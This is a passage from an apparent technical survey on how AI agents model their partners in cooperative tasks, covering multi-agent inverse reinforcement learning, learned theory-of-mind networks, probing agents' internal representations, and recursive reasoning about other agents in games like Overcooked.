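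Under any of the three models, an observer that is wrong about the effects of its partner's actions can infer the wrong reward. Suppose the onion-fetching cook is slow at plating, so plating takes it longer than the observer assumes. Or suppose it wrongly thinks the plates are gone, so it plans for a kitchen that differs from the real one. In both cases the observer is wrong about the effects that guide the cook's choices, and is likely to conclude that the cook likes onions. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on how the inferred reward can be badly wrong when the observer is mistaken about which options an agent was choosing from.

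### What several agents add

When agents act together, each one's behaviour is partly a response to the others. A cook that always walks on the left of the counter may prefer the left side, or may go there because its partner always takes the right. To tell these explanations apart, an observer must assume something about how the agents settle on a joint policy. A common assumption is that they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone.

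Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that one such equilibrium reveals little about the rewards. In their example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and 0 if they choose differently, so their rewards are always equal, as in a cooperative task. An observer that sees both hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. It learns nothing about the reward when both hunt hare, or when a hunter goes for stag alone. One reward function that fits this evidence gives both hunters −1 if they both choose hare. A partner with that reward would keep hunting stag whatever the observer did, whereas the real partner would switch to hare if it expected the observer to do so.

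Mistakes are useful here. If the hunters choose by softmax, each sometimes goes for hare, and how often it does depends on what it expects to gain. Freihaut and Ramponi work through a case in which one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. The observer already knows how rational each is and that the game is symmetric. Write A for the reward when both hunt stag and D when both hunt hare, and, when they choose differently, B for the one hunting hare and C for the one hunting stag. The two frequencies give

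0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.58

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.14

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1. The observer now knows what each hunter gains by matching the other, which rules out the misleading reward above. It still can't recover the four values. The observer gets two different equations only because one hunter is more rational than the other.

In larger games, an agent's choices reveal only the reward of each of its actions averaged over what the others tend to do. In Overcooked, each of the two cooks has six actions, so every state has 36 combinations of actions, and each may have a different reward. A cook's policy provides only five independent numbers per state. More data will not provide the missing information, but restricting the form of the reward may make it recoverable. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in some zero-sum games the observer can recover the reward up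 to a constant if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. For a team, that restriction would exclude any reward that two agents earn only by acting at the same moment, such as a reward for lifting something together.

Two later papers on competitive games address the remaining problems. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which only one reward function fits the players' behavior, and finds the whole set that fits when there is more than one. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does not assume that the observer knows how rational the players are, and estimates this along with the reward. To do so, it has to assume that the overall size of the reward parameters is known. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a more rational player with small rewards looks just like a less rational one with large rewards.

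### Learning rewards from recorded teamwork

Despite these limits, several methods estimate a separate reward for each agent from recordings of a group. The one by Yu and colleagues, MA-AIRL, assumes that the agents take turns to reconsider their actions. Each chooses by softmax, given what the others are currently doing, until the joint pattern settles. For each agent, the method then trains two networks against each other. One generates behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell it from the recordings by computing

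D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here q is the probability that the first network gave to the action, g is the estimated reward, and h is a learned version of Φ. The discriminator represents any shaping separately, through h, which is meant to leave g closer to the true reward.

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on 200 recorded episodes per task. In one task, three agents had to reach three landmarks together. The recorded experts scored −43.2 and random agents scored −391.3. MA-AIRL scored −47.5, while an earlier method that only imitates the experts scored −52.8. MA-AIRL had no information that the agents were cooperating, but the rewards it inferred for them were highly correlated with each other. In a competitive task, its inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones.

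Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, simplify the problem by estimating the value of an agent's own action averaged over the others' likely actions. This lets them treat each agent as a single agent in a changeable environment and apply single-agent IRL. In three domains, including Overcooked, they report that their method, MAMQL, often did two to five times better than earlier methods in reward earned, data needed and reward recovery.

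MA-AIRL has to try out policies in the environment while it learns. MAMQL can learn without doing this, but Haynam and colleagues got better results when it did. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings alone. It models each agent's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a landmark. For each action, a network predicts the total of each feature that will follow, given what the agent expects the others to do. Multiplying these totals by the agent's weights and adding the results gives the action's value. The weights therefore represent the agent's preferences separately from its expectations about others, which affect the totals.

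Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on a game called Gems, in which two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point or a purple gem together for 6. Half of the recordings showed cooperative play and half competitive. The experts averaged 3.58 points, MA-UITD 2.95, MAMQL 2.59 and MA-AIRL 0.52. MA-AIRL scored so low because it learned only to compete. The two older methods ranked in the opposite order on a purely cooperative task, in which two agents spread out over two landmarks. MA-AIRL scored −22.1 there and MAMQL −28.1. MA-UITD was again the best of the three at −21.8, close to the experts' −21.6.

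Agents can also reach the same place for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice that had to enter the same zone together to earn a reward. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, while the follower's depended more on its distance from the leader. The follower's inferred reward would therefore predict that it would follow the leader somewhere new, which a shared label such as "going to the zone" would not. However, the researchers allowed the inferred rewards to depend only on the positions of the mice and the distance between them.

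Zhang and colleagues look for rewards compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to find the true ones. Their method also assumes that each agent's expectations about the others are correct. A cook that wrongly expects its partner to do the plating would therefore seem to care little about plated soup. All these methods are also far from usable by an observer during a shared task. MA-UITD used between 500 and 4,000 episodes to learn each simulated game, whereas an observer may have only a few minutes with a new partner.

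### Using oneself as a template

EMOTE makes the problem easier with the strong assumption that the partner is like the observer. For everything the partner values, there must be something the observer values about as much. The partner follows a fixed policy, and the observer can see every situation the partner faces and every action it takes.

An imagination network alters the partner's situation until the observer would choose the action that the partner chose. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with an observer that collects green pellets and a partner that collects red ones. The partner sees a red pellet to its left and a green one below, and goes left. The observer would have gone down. If the network swaps the colours, the observer would go left too, so it infers that its partner values red pellets as it values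 green ones. Training penalises unnecessary changes, which keeps walls and floors as they are.

The observer then looks up how much it would value the altered situation, and takes that as the partner's value Q. It gets the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the best action in the next situation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The recovered reward function is unique and on the same scale as the observer's own, so the observer can add the two to take its partner into account.

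Senadeera and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the observer could eat two partners' pellets on the way to its own. An observer that ignored its partners ate 2.38 and 1.66 of their pellets per game on average. One version of EMOTE reduced this to 1.88 and 1.25, and the other to 1.75 and 1.08, and with both the observer nearly always finished its own task. An older method, relative entropy IRL, gave 1.90 and 1.26, so EMOTE's advantage in behaviour was small. But its estimates were more sensible, since it consistently inferred that the partners liked their own pellets, while two of the three older methods did not.

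The advantage was clearer in a game where the observer could open a door for its partner by pressing a button, at some loss to itself. In the version where one of the partner's pellets lay behind the door, the observer opened it in 40% and 38% of games with the two versions of EMOTE, compared with 17% with an older method of estimating the partner's reward and 9% with no partner model.

Inspecting the altered situations shows the effects of assuming that the partner is similar to the observer. The network usually replaced pellets that the partner did not want with bare floor. In the games where the agents could harm each other, it usually also removed the button, which the partner could not press. It therefore treats something the partner cannot use the same way as something it does not care about, much as a slow cook can be confused with an uninterested one. The assumption is also the only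 reason EMOTE arrives at a unique answer, because the partner's behaviour fits many reward functions. A partner that valued its pellets a tenth as much but collected them in the same way would get the same estimate. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method will do poorly if the partner's goals are more complex than the observer's or quite different, such as exploring instead of collecting.

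### A partner with a reason to teach

In all these methods, the partner behaves as if nobody were trying to learn from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) changed this by describing a game in which two agents share a reward function that only one of them knows. The paper was written with a person and a robot in mind, but the mathematics works for any two agents. Because both agents receive the same reward, the one that knows the reward function gains whenever the other learns it, and may do best by giving up some reward now to teach the other.

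Suppose a tomato soup is worth 0.48 and an onion soup 0.52, and only the partner knows this. The partner makes two soups while the observer watches. Then the observer makes either nine soups of one kind or five of each. If the partner maximises its own immediate reward, it makes two onion soups, worth 1.04. The observer concludes that onion soup is better, though not by how much, and makes nine more, for a total of 5.72. If the partner makes one soup of each kind, it earns only 1.00, but the observer infers that the two are worth about the same and makes five of each. The total is then 6.00, which is 0.28 higher even though the partner's own two soups earned 0.04 less.

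An observer that understands this can also learn more precisely. In the example, teaching is worthwhile whenever tomato soup is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55 (and onion soup the rest), so the observer can infer from one soup of each kind that the value lies in that range. Ordinary IRL assumes that the partner chose those soups for their immediate reward, so it would wrongly conclude that the two are worth exactly the same.

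Conversely, if the observer expects to be taught but its partner is only cooking, the observer will take two onion soups as evidence that tomato soup is worth less than 0.45, when it is worth 0.48. Teaching therefore works best if both agents know it is happening, but two agents that have just met may not know.

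## Must an agent be built to model its partner, or does it learn to?

In inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with assumptions about its partner, such as a list of possible goals, a degree of rationality, or a similarity to the observer itself. A neural network can instead learn from examples to predict an agent's next actions from its past behaviour. Several designs from 2018 to 2023 reserve part of the network for modelling the partner and give that part a separate training target. Other experiments reward an ordinary network only for the task, then examine its internal activity for evidence of a partner model.

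### A network that learns to size up strangers

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an observer that predicts the behavior of agents it has not encountered before. It has three parts. The character net turns each recording of an agent's past episodes into a row of numbers and adds the rows together to summarize how the agent differs from others. The mental-state net combines that summary with the agent's steps in the current episode to summarize the agent's present mental state. The prediction net uses both summaries and the current situation to estimate the probability of each next action, the object the agent will probably collect, and the places it will probably pass through.

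All three parts are trained together to make these predictions accurate. Each training example contains an unlabeled agent, so the network has to learn to infer an agent's characteristics from a few observations. The network's weights come to hold what the agents have in common, and the summaries hold what distinguishes each agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the summaries to a posterior.

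In the simplest experiment, agents chose among five actions at random, each agent with its own fixed probabilities. In one population nearly every agent strongly favoured a single action, while in another the preferences were weak. After an observer sees an agent go left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.96 that it will go left next time if it comes from the first population, but only 0.25 if it comes from the second. Networks trained on such populations came close to these optimal predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into them, but they predicted less well when the agents came from a population they had not trained on. The training population thus plays the same role as the list of goals and β in inverse planning.

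ToMnet also learned to allow for more than one explanation of the same behaviour. In a maze with four objects, most agents received a small penalty for each step, but for a fifth of them the penalty was so large that they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had once walked a long way to an orange object, the network predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere in the maze. If the agent had taken a green object that happened to be close, the network mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object next time, whatever the colour.

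For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents to reach a marked square and then collect their favourite object. The agents could see only a 5 × 5 window around themselves. When an agent stepped on the marked square, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would change places, sometimes out of its sight. ToMnet, which saw the whole maze, learned from the behaviour of 40 such agents and was tested on 40 new ones. In the test scenes, an agent saw its favourite object, left it to reach the marked square, and then either could or could not see the objects change places. ToMnet passed because its predictions took account of what the agent had missed. It had no built-in notion of belief, but its training data included agents acting on outdated information, so it could learn the pattern.

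However, ToMnet only observes other agents, and each of those agents acts alone in its maze. The experiments therefore don't show whether ToMnet's predictions would help a team.

### Using the observer's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, saved themselves a separate partner model by reusing the network with which the observer acts. Like EMOTE, their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), assumes that the partner resembles the observer, but it looks for a goal instead of a reward function. The policy network takes the situation, the agent's own goal and a guess at the partner's goal. To choose an action, the observer fills these in from its own point of view. To interpret its partner, it runs the same network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped, and obtains the probability of each action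 the partner might take. It then adjusts its guess z to make the action that the partner did take more probable:

z ← z + η ∇ log π(a | s, z, g)

Here a is the partner's action, s is the situation from the partner's position, g is the observer's own goal, η sets the size of the adjustment, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to z. The network's weights stay fixed while z changes. In most of the experiments, the observer made ten adjustments after each move. It then treated the highest-scoring goal as certain when choosing its action, so it could not hedge when the evidence was weak.

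In their coin game, two agents move around a grid with coins of three colours. Each agent knows its own assigned colour but not its partner's. At the end, both receive a² + b² − c², where a and b are the numbers of coins the team collected in the two assigned colours and c is the number in the third. If the team holds one coin of each colour, another in the partner's colour adds 3 points and another in the third colour subtracts 3. An agent that cannot tell these two colours apart therefore gains nothing, on average, by picking up either.

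SOM agents learned to collect clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the harmful third colour, but still fewer than in their own. In about 75% of episodes they settled on the right colour. Two of the comparison agents were also trained to predict their partner's next action and were right about half the time, but they collected as many coins in the third colour as in their partner's. They had a partner model of a sort, but it did not supply their policies with the partner's colour, which the score depended on.

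The advantage was smaller in a game where one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. To choose the right switch, it had to infer which of five doors its partner was heading for. SOM needed more steps to infer the goal in this game. It could also work only after each agent had learned both roles, because an agent uses its own policy to interpret its partner's actions. Raileanu and colleagues left new partners, and partners unlike the observer, for later work.

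### Partner data in training only

ToMnet and SOM both observe everything the partner does, which many agents cannot. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, LIAM, that uses the partner's data during training and does without it afterwards. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads only the observer's own observations and actions and condenses them into a summary zₜ. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct from zₜ what the partner is seeing and doing at that moment. Training minimises

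L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ | zₜ) ]

where oₜ and aₜ are the partner's observation and action, ôₜ is the reconstructed observation, and H is the length of the episode. The observer's policy receives zₜ as an extra input. After training, the observer keeps the network that produces zₜ and discards the decoder.

In one of the test games, two agents must each go to the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can exchange messages. LIAM's summary contains the agent's own colour, because the partner sees it. After ten steps, the decoder recovered this colour with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode, a red agent had inferred by the seventh step that it was blue, and headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing its partner's reactions, and after the tenth step it turned towards the red landmark.

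Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a recurrent agent that had no partner model and with a version that could always see the partner's data. In all three of their games, one of them cooperative, LIAM's score was closer to the full-access version's than to that of the agent with no partner model. An extra training target alone does not explain the gain, because the agent scored lowest of all the variants they tried when its decoder reconstructed the observer's own next observation and action instead of the partner's.

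In all these tests, the partners followed the same ten fixed policies as in training, so the scores do not show how well LIAM works with partners that follow other policies. The method also needs the partner to affect what the observer sees. If the partner is a cook behind a wall and nothing it makes is ever passed over the counter, the summary can describe only an average cook.

### Predictions that can be overwritten

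LIAM's summary is a row of unlabelled numbers. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained policies that output their predictions about other agents as concepts a designer has chosen. In an intermediate layer of the network, each number or small group of numbers has a fixed meaning, and training penalises the network when these values are wrong. In the "hard" version, the action depends only on these concepts. The "soft" version has fewer concepts and a side channel for other information.

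They tested the policies in a game of tag, where a team of defenders keeps attackers away from a goal. The concepts describe the opponents: how far away each one is and in what direction, whether one is in range, which one to pursue, and whether the attackers are coming along the left, along the right or at random. The partner models here are therefore models of adversaries, although the defenders use them to work as a team. Because the predictions have known places in the network, an algorithm that knew the true values could overwrite any that were wrong before the policy chose its action. The defenders' win rates were:

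| Setting | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In simulation, the hard policy's predictions were already good, so correcting them added little. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the predictions became badly wrong. Correcting them raised the hard policy from 0.25 to 0.95, which means that it could still play well and had failed because its predictions were wrong. The soft policy had no concepts for the opponents' distance and direction, the ones that mattered most, so nobody could correct them. The tests with real robots covered only 20 games per policy, but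 the hard policy's improvement is too large to be due to chance.

On real robots, the policy without concepts scored highest (0.35) when no correction was applied. It had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever its opponents did, so a policy can score respectably without a useful model of any other agent.

On the real robots, correcting only distance and direction gave a win rate of 0.80. Correcting the range and the target as well lowered it to 0.60, apparently because these changes made the prediction of the attackers' strategy worse. Improving one part of a partner model can therefore make the whole model worse if its parts are connected.

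Overwriting also changed how the defenders moved. When the researchers set the strategy concept to "left", the team shifted left to meet an attack from that side. An agent with the hard policy must be using its predictions, because it has nothing else to act on. But a designer must decide beforehand what is worth knowing about the other agents and supply the true values throughout training.

### Cooks trained only to deliver soup

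Mon-Williams and colleagues left all of this out. The agent in their kitchen is a standard recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. It gets a reward for soup and, early in training, some extra reward for intermediate steps, but none for predicting its partner. Its partners differ in how fast they prepare ingredients and serve soup.

The researchers trained this agent under three conditions. In the full condition, it met partners with many combinations of speeds and could assign their jobs. In the single-partner condition, it trained with one partner whose speeds never changed. In the third condition, it met the same variety of partners as in the full condition but could not assign their jobs. Instead, the partner switched jobs partway through, so the agent could still see it do both jobs.

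Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded the memory of each of the three agents while it worked with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, 20 times per partner and layout. On held-out episodes, linear probes predicted the partner's two speeds most accurately from the memory of the agent from the full condition, and much less accurately from that of the agent that could not influence its partner. Surprisingly, accuracy for the agent that had only ever known one partner fell in between. Meeting a variety of partners was therefore not enough to make an agent keep track of their speeds, since it also needed a use for the information.

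The observer's own speed mattered for the same reason. When the researchers made it faster, it tended to end up ignoring its partner, presumably because it could do most of the cooking itself. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn the task. They chose a speed in between, so partner models emerged in a kitchen the researchers had tuned to make such models useful.

Across the five layouts, the agent from the full condition delivered more soup than both the single-partner agent and a network with no memory. Another experiment tested whether an agent could revise its view of a partner. The researchers trained the agent with partners that sometimes changed mid-episode, then tested it with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. After 300 of the 600 steps, they replaced this partner with one that was slow at preparing and fast at serving. Soup deliveries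 slowed, then recovered as the agent moved its partner from preparing to serving. The agent's memory also came to resemble the memory it had in episodes with the second kind of partner from the start.

Even agents that could not see their partner adapted to it. These "blind" agents knew only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners, which prepared onions, ranged from faultless to completely random. With new partners, a blind agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. An agent that keeps finding the pot empty can work out that its partner is unreliable. But the scores don't show that the agents did this, because an agent might achieve the same score by responding to the state of the pot without representing its partner.

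These results show that an ordinary recurrent network can model its partner without a special part for doing so. Such a part might still help, since Mon-Williams and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that had it. Ordinary networks did worse in other experiments. The plain recurrent agent scored below LIAM in all three games, and the recurrent agents in the coin game never learned to tell their partner's colour from the harmful one.

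The results probably differed because the reward depended more directly on the partner's hidden trait in the kitchen than in the coin game. In the kitchen, the agent could give its partner a job, watch how quickly the work went, and get more soup soon after a good assignment. In the coin game, the reward came once, at the end, and combined the effects of every coin that either agent had collected. A separate training target can make up for such a weak signal, but it requires extra data. LIAM needs the partner's recorded observations and the concept policies need a source of true values, while the kitchen agent needed only varied partners and a reward that depended on them.

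### What a probe proves

A linear probe gives each possible answer k, such as "slow server", a score

wₖ · x + bₖ

where x is the list of activations, and the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ are what the probe learns. The answer with the highest score wins. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it cannot do much reasoning of its own. If it succeeds, the information was already in the activations in an accessible form. Three things can still make a successful probe misleading.

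An early study shows how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), which extends a workshop paper of 2018, used a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks, one each. The probe had to tell from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would end up at. At first it did suspiciously well. The agents had trained together for so long that each had a favourite landmark, and one of them went to the same place in 99% of episodes, so a probe could score highly by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore retrained the agents and shuffled their order in every episode, which weakened these preferences. The probe then scored between 55% and 80%, where guessing would give 33%. (The original agents also did much worse with unfamiliar partners, which is a problem of conventions.)

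A probe may also succeed on the activations because the information was already easy to read from the agent's input. The same study trained a second probe on the raw observations, and it did little better than chance. The network had therefore made its partners' intentions easier to read, even though it had no memory and saw only the current positions. Mon-Williams and colleagues used a weaker baseline, a probe trained on random numbers. Their probe did better than this baseline, which shows that the memory contains information about the partner's speed, but not how much of it a probe could have read from the observations alone. Their comparison of the three training conditions is more informative, because only the training differed between the networks.

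Finally, an agent may carry information that it never uses. A recurrent memory retains traces of much that has happened, and a partner's speed affects much of what happens in a kitchen. This probably explains why the probes could learn something about speed from the agent that had trained with only one partner and never needed to tell partners apart. Suppose a cook's memory includes two numbers whose signs indicate whether its partner is fetching onions or a dish. The first is always right, but the cook's policy uses only the second, which is sometimes wrong. A probe will rely on the first number and score 100%, although that number doesn't affect what the cook does.

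To find out whether an agent uses a piece of information, researchers can change it and see what follows. The probe's weights suggest how. Adding a multiple of wₖ to the activations,

x′ = x + α wₖ

makes the probe more inclined to answer k, and the size of α sets how strongly. If the agent then acts as though k were true, the activations that changed were part of what steered it.

### Correcting a driver's predictions

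In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on simulated cars. The cars are not a team, since each has its own destination and they have no common score. But a car, like a cook, has to predict where the others will be before it can choose its own path.

The study covered three driving policies. One imitated recorded human drivers, one had learned by reinforcement learning, and the third was SMART, an existing model that predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. The reinforcement-learning policy drove well by the usual measures. On new scenes, it reached its destination 98.9% of the time and hit another vehicle 2.3% of the time.

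Probes gave less reassuring results for episodes that ended in a crash. Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For the imitating policy, the signal for the area close to the car was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the crash, and rose clearly only in the last second, too late to steer away. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to examine. Jeon and colleagues compared the crashes with the average over whole episodes, not with close encounters that ended safely, so the results do not establish that late predictions caused the crashes. Predictions may be just as late when nothing goes wrong.

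Both policies also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other cars, which should have made the task easier. They had come to depend on other cars in some way unrelated to avoiding them.

Jeon and colleagues altered the activations for one nearby vehicle in an early layer of the network so that a probe would place that vehicle in a different square. They used a second probe, on a later layer, to decode where the car itself planned to go. In some scenes, they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction the network had made about the other vehicle's position.

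| Policy | Plan adapted to the inserted vehicle | Plan improved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plans responded in most cases, so the predictions about other vehicles do feed into planning. The imitating policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for it. When the researchers inserted a random position instead of the correct one in a few scenes, the plan sometimes stayed the same and sometimes became a zigzag. This suggests that the improvements came from the content of the correction, not merely from disturbing the network.

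The evidence for corrections is thin. They succeeded in 20 of 34 cases, and the outcome was itself decoded by a probe. Jeon and colleagues did not measure whether the cars with corrected predictions avoided a crash. Zabounidis and colleagues did measure games won, but they had built a network in which every action had to pass through the predictions. For networks not designed this way, there is now some evidence that predictions affect plans, but neither study tested whether the changes in plans affect performance.

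Interventions can also fail. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a small, informal gridworld study from 2026, a probe identified which of three corridors an agent's partner was heading for with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect), but injecting the representation of a different corridor did not redirect the agent. The agent may still have used other information about its partner. The cook with two numbers in its memory would give the same result, because changing the number the probe relies on would not affect the other number, which also tracks the partner and controls the cook's behaviour.

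Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter their agents' activations, so how far the cooks rely on the speeds that the probes found can so far only be inferred from the cooks' behaviour. They propose starting an agent with the memory left over from an earlier episode and testing whether it adapts faster when it meets the same partner again. This test would not depend on finding the right direction with a probe.

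## How deeply should agents reason about each other's reasoning?

An observer and its partner may model each other at the same time. Suppose two cooks approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A cook that ignores the other walks on. A cook that expects the other to walk on waits, and a cook that expects the other to wait walks on. Whether they collide depends on how far each has taken this reasoning, and neither can see how far the other has taken it.

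The *order* of an agent's theory of mind is the number of levels deep it reasons about its partner's reasoning. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and picks the action that goes best with it. In general, an order-k agent assumes that its partner is of order k − 1. Game theorists have a very similar hierarchy called level-k reasoning. Nash equilibrium is its limit at infinite depth, as *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) explains. Two agents that each infer what the other values face what *Game Theory of Mind* calls an infinite regress, so a real agent has to stop at some finite order.

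### Planning with models inside models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned this recursion into a general planning framework, the interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, a single agent cannot see the whole state of its surroundings, so it keeps a belief about that state. In an interactive POMDP, the agent's belief covers pairs (s, m), where s is the state of the surroundings and m is a model of the partner. The model may be a simple habit, such as choosing at random, or it may include the partner's own beliefs, abilities and rewards. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, an interactive POMDP takes one agent's viewpoint, whether or not the other agents share its goals.

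After each step, the observer updates its belief by

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(aₚ | m) · P(s′ | s, a, aₚ) · P(o | s′, a, aₚ) · P(m′ | m, s′, a, aₚ)

Here a and o are the observer's own action and observation, aₚ is the partner's action, and the sum runs over the earlier pairs (s, m) and the partner's possible actions. For each earlier pair, the observer considers what the partner would have done, how the surroundings would have changed, and how well that fits what the observer now sees. The last factor is recursive because the observer must work out what the partner probably saw to know how the partner has revised its beliefs.

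Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Finding the prize earns 10 points, finding the tiger loses 100, and listening loses 1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time, and the tiger's position is redrawn at random whenever anyone opens a door. An agent playing alone that hears two growls from the left is 97% sure the tiger is there. When a second agent is present, an order-0 agent treats it as noise. If it assumes a 20% chance per turn that a door opens, it is 95% sure after the same two growls. An agent that models the other agent's actions can also use the creak of a door, which suggests that the other agent opened one and the tiger may have moved. If it starts from the same 20% and hears a creak with the second growl, it is just under 90% sure, and with one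 move left, listening becomes a better choice than opening a door.

Reasoning at deeper levels requires much more computation. If the observer considers up to M models at each level, solving an interactive POMDP with l levels requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 planning problems for two levels and 1,000 for three. Each of these is already hard (PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, undecidable over an infinite one). *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full belief with a limited number of samples. This saves a lot of computation, but the total still grows exponentially with depth because the method draws new samples at every level. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces computation by assuming that the agents can see the full state, but solving one level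 still requires solving all the levels below it.

### Two agents that must choose differently

Deeper reasoning can also make a team perform worse. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small game. In each of 15 rounds, two agents choose A or B at the same time, without talking. They score 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum is 75. Every game starts from matching choices, and in the simplest version each agent remembers only its partner's last choice.

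Suppose both have just chosen A. Their next choices depend on their order:

| Order | Expects its partner to choose | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A again | B |
| 1 | B, because an order-0 partner switches | A |
| 2 | A, because an order-1 partner stays | B |

Two order-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A and clash in every round. Two order-0 agents also clash, because they switch back and forth together. If an order-0 agent meets an order-1 agent, the order-0 agent switches, the order-1 agent stays, and they score. In the next round the order-0 agent again sees its partner on A and picks B, as its partner expects, so they keep scoring. An order-2 agent succeeds with an order-1 partner in the same way, but clashes with an order-0 partner because both switch.

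Mu and colleagues built agents of each order from a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (since superseded). An agent of order 1 or 2 first simulated a partner one order below itself, then chose its own action with that prediction in its input. They ran each pairing 30 times in the matrix game and in three other tasks. In two navigation tasks, the agents had to reach separate goals on a small grid without blocking each other, and in the second of these one agent had to back away from its goal to let the other pass. The last task was an Overcooked kitchen with a symmetrical layout. The researchers counted a failed run as taking the maximum number of steps.

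| Task | Pairs one order apart | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, remembering one round (points) | 75 | 0 |
| Matrix game, with counts of past choices (points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Navigation 1 (steps, at most 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Navigation 2 (steps, at most 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 43.8 to 51.0 | 83.5 to 100 |

The other pairs did a little better when they could see counts of past choices. Agents that switch back and forth together soon have nearly equal counts for A and B, so neither option is clearly best, and the language model's randomness sometimes leads them to choose differently. Two order-1 agents never switched, so their counts never evened out and they still scored 0.

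### Estimating the partner's order

The agents in this experiment could not revise their assumption about their partner's order. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that runs three predictors side by side, one for a partner of each order from 0 to 2. After every move it checks which of them were right. It then acts on the forecast of one predictor, which it selects in one of two ways. "Follow the leader" takes the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far. "Hedge" gives each predictor a weight w, starting at 1, and updates it by

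w ← w · e^(−ℓ)

where ℓ is 1 after a wrong prediction and 0 after a right one. It then draws a predictor at random in proportion to the weights. If only the order-1 predictor was wrong in the first round, its chance of selection falls from 0.33 to 0.16.

In the kitchen, the adaptive agent could not infer its partner's order from the moves until the fifth step, when both cooks wanted the same place by the pot. An order-0 partner went for that place anyway, while an order-1 partner held back. On the next step, the adaptive agent gave way to the order-0 partner but went ahead with its ingredient when paired with the order-1 partner.

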